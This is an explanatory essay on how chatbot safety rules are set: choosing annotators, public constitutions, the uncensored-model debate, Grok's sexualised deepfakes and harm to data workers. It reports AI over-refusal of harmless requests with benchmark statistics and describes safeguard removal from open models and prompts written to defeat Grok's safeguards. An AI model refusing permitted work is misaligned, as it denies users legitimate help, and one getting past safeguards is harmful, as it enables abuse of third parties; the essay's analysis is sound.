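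For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from, and found only eight. In the datasets they examined, they estimated that a team recruited without regard to culture would mark roughly 10 per cent of items as safe when people with a particular set of cultural values would consider them unsafe. Some of those people's objections may be mistaken. Cultural background also explained only about 5 per cent of the variation between individual raters on average, so a company that hired one person from each region would still miss most of the disagreement.

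Annotators' own judgment is useful only on subjects they know about. Someone who has heard racist jokes for years may be a good judge of them, but that experience doesn't help with checking references. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, although they could have found this out by clicking on them.

### Choosing a jury

If annotators disagree, someone has to decide whose labels count. Most classifiers follow the majority by default, often without anyone having considered whether they should. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a method that makes the designer choose. They tested it on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had also given details such as their gender, race and politics. The method has four steps:

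1. A program learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. It works much like software that predicts how a viewer will rate a film, and uses the text, the annotator's groups and that person's own past ratings.
2. The designer fills the seats on a jury, usually twelve, by description. Half might go to women, for example, or four to Black conservatives.
3. The program draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
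4. The median of these averages becomes the verdict, and the designer can see how many of the juries would have decided differently.

Take the mild joke about a minority's cooking. Suppose the program predicts a rating of 1.6 from members of that minority and 0.6 from everyone else, and that an average of 1 or more counts as toxic. If $k$ of the twelve jurors belong to the minority, the average is

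$$\frac{1.6k + 0.6(12-k)}{12} = 0.6 + \frac{k}{12}$$

The joke's average score is 0.93 with four minority jurors, which makes it acceptable, and 1.02 with five, which makes it toxic. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so the designer can at least see when a single seat decides the outcome. They also let the jury's makeup vary with the subject, so that a comment about women's issues could go to a jury with more women.

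They then asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The original annotators were 74 per cent white. Compared with them, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. These juries changed an average of 13.6 per cent of an ordinary classifier's decisions, more often on comments that had divided the annotators. The ordinary classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others, missing Black annotators' ratings by an average of 1.12 points and Asian annotators' by 0.83. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

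Most of the moderators wanted diverse juries, or wanted the groups that the comments targeted to have more say. But three of them gave a group more or less say partly according to whether they expected it to find the right comments toxic, which is close to picking jurors for their verdicts.

Coyne counts jury learning as a clear case of treating annotators as authorities, but it fits his account awkwardly. He thinks annotators get their authority from being a random or representative group that works independently of the designers. In jury learning, the designer picks the jury, the jurors never talk to each other, and none of them has read the comment being judged. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that real jurors deliberate and that the parties to a trial argue over who sits on the jury. They suggest that companies publish the make-up of their juries and let the people affected challenge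 it.

### Asking the public for principles

Members of the public can also write the rules and leave individual judgements to software. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project that tried this. The project built on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which an AI rater compares outputs against a written list of principles called a constitution.

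The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, although the survey company's tools didn't let them balance the sample by race. They left out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Participants knew that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. They voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant.

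Software then found two opinion groups among the participants, based on how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement that 90 per cent of each group supports scores 0.81. A statement supported by all of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one also has 90 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.70. The cut-off was about 0.723, so only the first statement would get into the constitution.

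*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses the objection, since the larger group can't get a statement adopted if the smaller one dislikes it. But it only protects groups that show up in the voting patterns. People who make up 2 per cent of the sample probably won't form a group of their own, and the other members of the group they are placed in can outvote them.

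Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it did about as well as the other in language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

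The model with the public's constitution refused some questions less often and others more often. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution declined to answer. But it apparently declined more often to give opinions on political survey questions. Huang and colleagues think the public's emphasis on objectivity explains both changes, but it's hard to be sure because they couldn't directly measure whether a model followed its constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

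### PRISM and Community Alignment

Other researchers have kept the usual comparisons between outputs but recruited a much wider range of people to make them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that matched the British and American censuses. The participants came from 75 countries, according to Arzberger and colleagues. They filled in a survey about their backgrounds and how they wanted chatbots to behave, then rated answers in their own conversations with chatbots. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidelines about what makes a good answer. Each rating links to a pseudonymous profile, so a designer can see what kind of person preferred a particular answer.

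That freedom makes the ratings harder to compare because, as Saakyan and colleagues point out, each person rated a different conversation. If a Brazilian gives an answer about abortion a low rating and a Kenyan gives another a high one, they may disagree about abortion, or they may have asked different questions and received answers of different quality.

Another problem is that annotators can only choose among the answers a model gives them, as researchers at Meta found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). They give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious annotator who would prefer a reply that affirms their faith can't show that by choosing among them.

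To see how often this happens, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose the answer they preferred out of four. The researchers had picked three of the answers to represent two opposed values and a balance between them. The fourth was the default answer of a Llama model. The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

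Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

That figure probably overstates the gap somewhat. Each person's place on a scale depended on perhaps seven choices, so even people with identical values would have differed slightly by chance. An AI judge classified the models' answers, and it was right on 80 to 91 per cent of answers that the researchers had already labelled. The people also chose from options that included both extremes, while the models wrote their default answers.

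The most important finding for annotation, which doesn't depend on the 41 per cent figure, is that a model is more likely to include traditional values when asked to write several diverse answers together. When a model produced four answers independently, the set included at least one with traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60 per cent. Doing this with one model worked better than collecting independent answers from 21 models.

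Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so designers can see how people disagree about identical text. Annotators explained their choice in 44 per cent of cases. Unlike a preference alone, an explanation could show whether someone preferred the refusal to the joke about a minority because the joke was cruel or because it wasn't funny.

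### Different roles need different arrangements

Coyne argues that a company should decide what role its annotators have before it recruits them, because each role needs its own arrangements:

| Annotators are there to | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels and agreement between annotators | A single yes or no is usually enough |
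| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | Agreement between annotators | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a community's opinions | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
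| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Agreement among annotators is a good sign when they are all trying to get the same fact right, but it's a poor test of annotators who were chosen because they differ.

Screening annotators for agreement with the designers does the most damage when the annotators are meant to represent the public. Their claim to authority depends on resembling the public, and screening removes that resemblance. A single test can fill most of a team with people who tend to agree with the designers, as in the earlier example of a 75 per cent cut-off. If a company then held a vote among them and called the result the public's verdict, it would already have settled most of the outcome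 by choosing the voters. Training annotators on worked examples or overruling their judgments also takes away their independence.

For this reason Coyne thinks annotators can't be both representatives and extensions of the designers. They usually can't be both witnesses and extensions either, since the two roles aim at different standards. An exception is when a designer sincerely wants to know what the community thinks, and would then do best to recruit annotators as a pollster would. Annotators can be both witnesses and representatives, which Coyne illustrates with a comparison to juries borrowed from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because the jurors were chosen at random.

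He advises using different processes for different kinds of judgement. Experts would judge whether a medicine dose is correct, and a sample of the community would judge whether it's offensive to repeat words from a popular song. Representatives would decide political questions, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks that declining to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. He acknowledges that if one group finds an answer accurate and another finds it offensive, someone still has to decide how much each judgement counts.

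### Objections and replies

Nobody elected these annotators, and most got the work by signing up to a website. Of the 28 regular Anthropic crowdworkers who answered a survey, 19 were white, one was Black and none were over 54. Arzberger and colleagues discuss the "tyranny of the crowd worker", in which a few annotators, or the people who write their guidelines, set the standards for everyone else.

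Coyne agrees that a lone annotator has no authority over anyone. But he points to philosophers who argue for choosing legislators by lot, and thinks a random and representative group of annotators could have similar authority if the company consented. He compares this to a government setting up an independent agency. The comparison holds only if the company can't withdraw its consent after a decision it dislikes, because otherwise the group is only giving advice. Even if its decisions were binding, a group of Americans would have little claim to decide what a chatbot tells people in Brazil.

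A representative group can also be wrong. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that large groups do better than their members when people judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But if most people have never encountered a particular harm and each recognises it only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will recognise it about 2 per cent of the time. Recruiting more people then makes the result worse, even if the group matches the census.

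This is a serious problem for anyone who wants annotators to act as witnesses. The remedy is to give more weight to people who know the harm, as jury learning allows. Those who want annotators to act as representatives can reply that legislatures also pass bad laws, and that people often have reason to obey them anyway. Coyne adds that a panel's view of what is harmful must at least be reasonable. That limit seems right, but if the designers decide which views are reasonable, they take back some of the power they gave the panel.

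The company also chooses the questions. Huang and colleagues are unusually open about the choices they made themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting and matched the number of ideas in the public's constitution to the number in Anthropic's. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing a model's principles wouldn't enable it to do that. They also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict. The public's constitution has principles favoring both the most respectful response and the one that best helps humanity. Refusing to joke about a minority may be more respectful, but telling the joke may be more helpful to the person who asked, so the public's rules don't settle the case any better than OpenAI's did.

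They reply that they added few ideas of their own, reworded statements as little as possible and published their data and code so that others could check their work. Bai and colleagues had suggested going further, writing that researchers alone shouldn't decide how AI systems behave. They proposed that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect the comparisons, and that more of society should be involved in how it did so. Such an organisation could choose the questions, the possible answers and the people who judge them, but AI companies would still decide whether to train on the results.

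## The case for uncensored models, and the case against

Even if a company chose its annotators at random, everyone who used its chatbot would still get the same refusals. People who see refusals as censorship want users to be able to choose a model without them. Eric Hartford defended this view in his 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, after releasing several such models.

### Hartford's argument

Hartford was writing about open models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them. At the time, many of those makers had trained their models on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, which taught the models when to refuse and how to word it. OpenAI's choices about what to refuse, and the work of the annotators it had paid, therefore shaped models whose makers may never have hired an annotator. Hartford thought these models reflected American popular culture,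 American law and a progressive political bias, but gave no measurements.

One of the refusals he quotes is rather silly. A user had asked for help with a spy puzzle that involved hiding the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of five quotations about success. The answer in the training data was a refusal to assist with espionage. The message has 13 letters, so the puzzle couldn't be solved with five quotations anyway, and a helpful answer would have pointed that out.

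Hartford gives four reasons for wanting uncensored models:

- Countries differ, and so do the political and religious groups within them. Each should have a model that suits it.
- Refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as novels with evil characters, erotic role-play, research and plain curiosity.
- People should control the software on their own computers, just as they control their toasters and cars.
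- Anyone who wants to build their own values into a model needs to start from one without somebody else's.

He also thinks OpenAI's safety training is pretty good for general purposes, and he agrees that a popular public chatbot should resist questions about making bombs. But he argues that uncensored models should exist as well.

The argument from culture is a better case for giving people a choice of models than for removing refusals. A conservative religious community might want a chatbot that refuses more than ChatGPT does, such as one that won't write erotica. Hartford would tell the community to start with an uncensored model and add its own rules. But removing refusals leaves most of what a model has learned in place. The 21 models that Meta's researchers tested leaned towards secular values in ordinary advice, where there was nothing to refuse. To get a model that reflects its outlook,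 the community would have to collect examples or labels from its own members, which means hiring annotators or finding volunteers.

The argument from legitimate uses is harder to answer. A crime novelist needs a convincing murderer, and a comedian may want to see a degrading joke about a minority to write a sketch mocking the people who tell it. A company can't easily tell these users from others who type the same words, so any rule will fail some users.

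Hartford's ownership argument is strongest when someone runs a model privately and nobody else sees the output. He adds that users are responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a knife or a lighter. But car owners still have to obey speed limits, and owning a computer doesn't settle whether someone may use it to make fake nude pictures of a neighbour.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals from open models, is more worried about power. In NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he said that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He thinks that if only powerful people can use unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever. His worry has some basis, since Anthropic's Mythos has fewer safeguards than the general-use Fable.

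### Refusals of harmless requests

Models also refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model may refuse to answer it because of the word "kill". Over-refusal can be a side effect of safety training, because a model that learns to reject more harmful requests may also reject more of the harmless ones that resemble them.

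*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds that they refused between 0.26 and 40.70 per cent of harmless requests. Llama-3-8B, for instance, wouldn't create a website featuring "debatable content". The models that refused more harmless requests weren't any better at refusing harmful ones. The correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was −0.03.

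A comparison between models can't establish that developers could get rid of over-refusal without increasing harmful compliance. Suppose two developers can each cut harmful compliance from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but only by refusing slightly more harmless requests. The more skilled developer goes from refusing 2 per cent of harmless requests to 4 per cent, and the less skilled one from 22 to 24. Both face a trade-off, yet the correlation between harmful compliance and over-refusal across the four models is only about −0.1, because the difference in skill hides the trade-off. The 21 models do suggest that some developers manage the trade-off much better than others, which is a stronger reason to train models to refuse more precisely than to remove refusals altogether.

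Biology has some of the highest refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research requests, some of them benign. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of the benign requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 per cent. Across all the requests, benign or not, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 per cent and DeepSeek R1 refused none. The Claude figures come from only 12 benign requests, each tried five times, so a different dozen could change them a lot. Separate classifiers may account for some of the refusals, and Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models.

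In the same tests, refusals depended heavily on how the requests were framed. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6 per cent of the requests under the standard framing and 86.7 per cent under another. A biologist who got the second result would reasonably feel censored, even if nobody at Amazon had decided that the research was unacceptable.

### Deciding what counts as censored

Anyone uncensoring a model has to decide which answers were censored. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but Hartford also wanted to remove "biased answers". A reader asked in the comments how anyone would identify these, and whether Hartford would just be adding his own bias in another direction. The essay doesn't address this. An answer that Hartford finds progressive may seem neutral to someone else, so removing it takes the same kind of judgement he objects to OpenAI making.

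The American search company Perplexity had to make many such judgements in February 2025, when it released R1 1776, a modified version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The original often repeated Communist Party messaging when asked about subjects that China censors. According to eWeek, when asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, it restated China's claim to Taiwan and gave no financial forecast. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis, including the risk that China would retaliate through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

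People made the important decisions at each stage. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes Perplexity as saying that human experts identified about 300 topics "known to be censored by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Perplexity then built a classifier to detect censored topics in several languages and used it to gather 40,000 user prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that finding good answers to these prompts was one of the hardest parts. Perplexity hasn't disclosed exactly where it got them.

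The choice of topics limited what "uncensored" could mean. The experts were looking for Chinese censorship, so the project offers little to an American who thinks chatbots are too squeamish about sex or race. The company's point of view is clear from the name, which refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

Perplexity's tests also measured something narrower than its claims. Perplexity describes *R1 1776* on its page as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, with human annotators and AI raters judging how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. A false answer could do well on that test if it was confident and detailed. The annotators also had to decide when an answer was too sanitised, and that standard is about as vague as "harmful".

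None of this makes Perplexity's judgements as bad as the ones they replaced. A model that discusses a massacre instead of changing the subject gives readers claims they can check. But that is an argument about accuracy and access to information, and it has to be made topic by topic. Some of the 300 topics probably concern well-documented events, while informed people disagree about others, such as what Taiwan's status ought to be. On the disputed topics, Perplexity could remove the Party's answer but had to choose a replacement.

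### How many people use uncensored models

Many people remove refusals from open models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, with models that appeared to have had their safeguards weakened or removed. By September 2025 these had been downloaded at least 43.1 million times. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular small model, had 38.4 million downloads.

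The number of downloads doesn't show the number of users, since one person may download the same model to several machines, and a single download may serve many people. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the models may never have had a refusal removed. Twenty accounts supplied 86 per cent of the downloads.

Later figures suggest rapid growth. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when a program that automates uncensoring became popular, and about 338 a month after that. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) starts from a larger collection of 17,104 models, but these are only candidates, found by searching for related terms and the names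 of popular models.

There is less evidence about what people do with these models, because anyone can run them offline. 10a Labs looked instead at 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent and cybersecurity tools 16 per cent, while only 92 applications were for sexual role-play or stories. Hartford's Dolphin models powered 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because a popular program for running models at home offers them by default, so convenience probably explains more of their success than the essay does.

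10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, and the rest as ambiguous. An AI model sorted them, and no human checked a sample. The malicious category covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards, a description vague enough to include harmless content. Most of the applications also seem obscure. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or an average of roughly seven each.

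### What refusals prevent

The case against uncensored models is that they help people do serious harm and that nobody can stop them. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and to five that still had their original safety training. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the others with 19.2 per cent.

That is a large difference in how willing the models are to answer, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Partial answers counted as compliance, and a willing model can give faulty instructions. Sokhansanj also drew some of the categories of unsafe request from Chinese rules on generative AI as well as from European law. The same frank answer about Chinese politics could therefore count as a safety failure in this test and a success in Perplexity's.

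Reports of actual misuse are still mostly anecdotes. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a cybercrime forum where someone wanted an AI that would make scam calls. NPR also reports legitimate uses. Police may want to simulate a terrorist attack, and security researchers may need a model that will discuss how criminals work.

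Weidmann compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at an American counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worries most about models encouraging users, which search engines don't do. Some of the modified models have a bubbly tone and will tell a user that building a bomb is a great idea. Hunter imagines this happening to somebody with no other social connections.

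The essay *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* argues that training on human feedback protects everyday users well from harm they didn't go looking for, but that determined adversaries can get around it. If so, a skilled criminal gains less from an uncensored model than the compliance rates suggest, since he could already get answers in other ways. A lonely or suicidal person who would never have tried to trick a chatbot loses more when refusals are removed. Hartford's comparison with a knife doesn't cover this case, because a chatbot, unlike a knife, can talk someone into doing harm.

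Besides refusing requests, a company that runs its own chatbot can watch for patterns of abuse, close an account or contact the police. The developer of an open model can't see what people ask it on their own computers and can't recall it. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original seldom makes the model unavailable. How much this matters depends on what open models can do. They are less than a year behind the best closed models, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited by NPR.

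### Grok

Grok is different because xAI controls it and could restrict it at any time. The company chose to market it as refusing fewer requests. xAI promised from the start that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and later offered a "spicy mode" for sexual content.

Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025. By January 2026, users were making realistic fake sexualised images of real people, mostly women, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, describes a letter in which 35 attorneys general called some of this behaviour "a feature, not a bug". They wanted xAI to remove the existing images and act against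 the users who had made illegal ones. The D.C. Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*, also lists a demand that xAI let everyone on Musk's social network X decide whether Grok could edit their content.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. The same month, Bell's *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (2026) cited a report that "NSFW" (not safe for work) uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic.

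That share is good evidence of demand but poor evidence of harm, because it counts both an erotic story about two invented adults, which Hartford would defend as a fair and legal use, and a fake nude of a classmate. Some customers wanted even fewer limits. The title of Novak (2026), *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, comes from complaints about Grok that consumers sent to the US Federal Trade Commission.

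On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports Virginia's claim that the companies left out safeguards most major developers use and misled the public in January by saying they had fixed the problem. Virginia says users could still make sexualized images through a separate app and website. The state is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and any profits from the violations. One of the companies, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without their consent have no place on its services, and that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. No court has ruled on the claims, and both states rely heavily on news reports.

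Virginia's evidence includes Grok's system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" and added that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. In another setting, the first instruction would be a sensible way to reduce over-refusal, and it resembles Surge AI's advice to annotators not to overthink the rules. A company can reasonably assume good intent behind a question about office break-ins, because a wrong guess reveals very little. But a wrong guess about a sexual image can produce abuse material showing a child, so the company can reasonably refuse whenever there is doubt.

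The evidence so far concerns the system prompt and missing safeguards, and it shows little about what Grok's annotators taught it. xAI's instructions to annotators about "woke ideology" dealt with a different subject.

xAI has also argued that users are to blame. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. As Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, explains, the company accuses him of writing prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, while it faces claims elsewhere that it should answer for what users make. Hartford also holds users responsible, but he was writing about models that people run themselves. xAI ran Grok on its own computers, charged for it and connected it to a social network where the images could spread. None of Hartford's four reasons gives a user, or a company, a claim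 on the likeness of someone who never agreed to be in the picture.

### Looser rules at other companies

Surge and GlobalLogic have loosened their guidelines more narrowly. Their changes address complaints like Hartford's about legitimate uses, and neither change required a model that never refuses.

OpenAI considered going further. When it revised its Model Spec in February 2025, it was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica while still forbidding sexual deepfakes. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting that December. OpenAI postponed the change, then put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. The plan would have given adults much of what Hartford asks for in fiction and role-play, but it depended on reliably distinguishing adults from children, and OpenAI would still have decided which erotica was acceptable.

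Adults who don't want to wait can pay a smaller company. Venice.ai sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, including an uncensored one it commissioned from Hartford. Uncensored models are still unusual on online services. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored.

A company that allows more sexual material also needs people to look at it, as Microsoft's contractors did with the She-Hulk pictures.

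## The view that harm to the workers is the main ethical question

Worker organisations, and many researchers who study digital labour, think the people who train a chatbot have a more urgent ethical claim than its users. Arguments about whose values a chatbot should reflect, or whether it should refuse requests at all, are mostly about the users. A chatbot declines to describe child abuse partly because a company paid someone to read and label such descriptions. Companies also pay people to coax this kind of text out of a model so that it learns not to produce it. Those who put the workers first argue that if this work injures people, the harm matters more than whether the finished chatbot is slightly too strict or too lax.

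People can hold this view whatever they think about refusals, and it doesn't imply that companies should stop the work. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-known case comes from Perrigo's investigation for TIME. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. Workers in Kenya labelled them so that OpenAI could train a toxicity classifier, which it later built into ChatGPT to catch offensive answers before users saw them. OpenAI confirmed this and said that the work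 also helped it remove toxic text from training data. These workers were therefore teaching a filter what to block, rather than ranking a chatbot's answers, and they had some influence on the text used to train later models.

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, which dealt with sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. Sama disputed much of what the workers said:

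| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and two workers could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |
| Why the work ended | Managers blamed bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook | OpenAI had asked for illegal images |

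A worker who read 250 passages in nine hours would have had about two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight minutes for one who read 70. Some passages were about 100 words long and others well over 1,000, so a worker on the faster schedule would have had to skim the long ones.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama replied that this also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Any outsourcing firm has costs like these, so the ratio is less informative than the pay itself. The most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of about $170 a month and got roughly $70 more because the material was explicit. They took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Minimum wages normally apply before tax, so the real gap was probably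 smaller.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality, and called the work torture. OpenAI said it hadn't set productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. It said it had understood that workers could opt out of anything without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. But a client that relies on its contractor's description won't find out whether workers can leave their desks to see a counsellor.

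The arrangement collapsed in February 2022, after Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. It also said it had ended the pilot immediately and dismissed people who hadn't vetted the request properly. OpenAI said that it had never wanted images in those categories, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it hadn't opened the files.

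The workers heard another explanation, and both may be true. On 14 February, TIME published an investigation of the Facebook moderators whom Sama employed in the same city. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down. All four workers said they were told the article was the reason.

Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. OpenAI put their final value at about $150,000. Most of the workers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. Managers told them that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such material. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one worker said.

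### Provoking models and rating their answers

Unlike the Sama workers, who read existing text, some workers have to help produce disturbing text. The news agency AFP read court documents from several American lawsuits against Scale AI, in which workers gave examples of subjects they had to discuss with a chatbot, including how to commit suicide, poison someone or commit murder. Adversarial testing can involve such conversations. A reader can skim a disturbing passage, but a tester has to think up the question, read the answer and try again if the model refuses.

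The workers accuse Scale of exposing them to traumatising material without adequate safeguards, failing to pay them and misclassifying them as contractors. Scale declined to comment on the cases but acknowledged that some tasks include sensitive content. It said it always warns workers first, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

Some workers have written the chatbot's side of the conversation. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day labelling every frame of pornographic videos. He then started a second job as the human behind AI sex bots, exchanging messages with lonely people he suspected were in the United States, while an algorithm assigned his persona. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and eventually stopped working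 for AI companies.

Google's raters at GlobalLogic were paid better than this, but some describe similar distress. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces in full the Guardian's investigation of the company, which drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters", many of them former teachers and writers. Sawyer, the rater who described Gemini's new rule on slurs, accepted a job as a "writing analyst" in spring 2024, expecting to write. At first she mostly checked meeting summaries and only occasionally flagged violent or sexual material, but flagging such material later became her whole job. She had about ten minutes for each task. She told the newspaper that the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks, and that her employer gave her no mental health support.

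Another GlobalLogic worker described "sensitivity tasks", which included rating answers to the question "what are the benefits to conscripted child soldiers?" She found it disturbing that people and machines discussed horrible things so casually. A calm answer to that question contains no slurs or gore, so a toxicity classifier might miss it, and raters have to read this kind of text closely.

### How much harm the evidence shows

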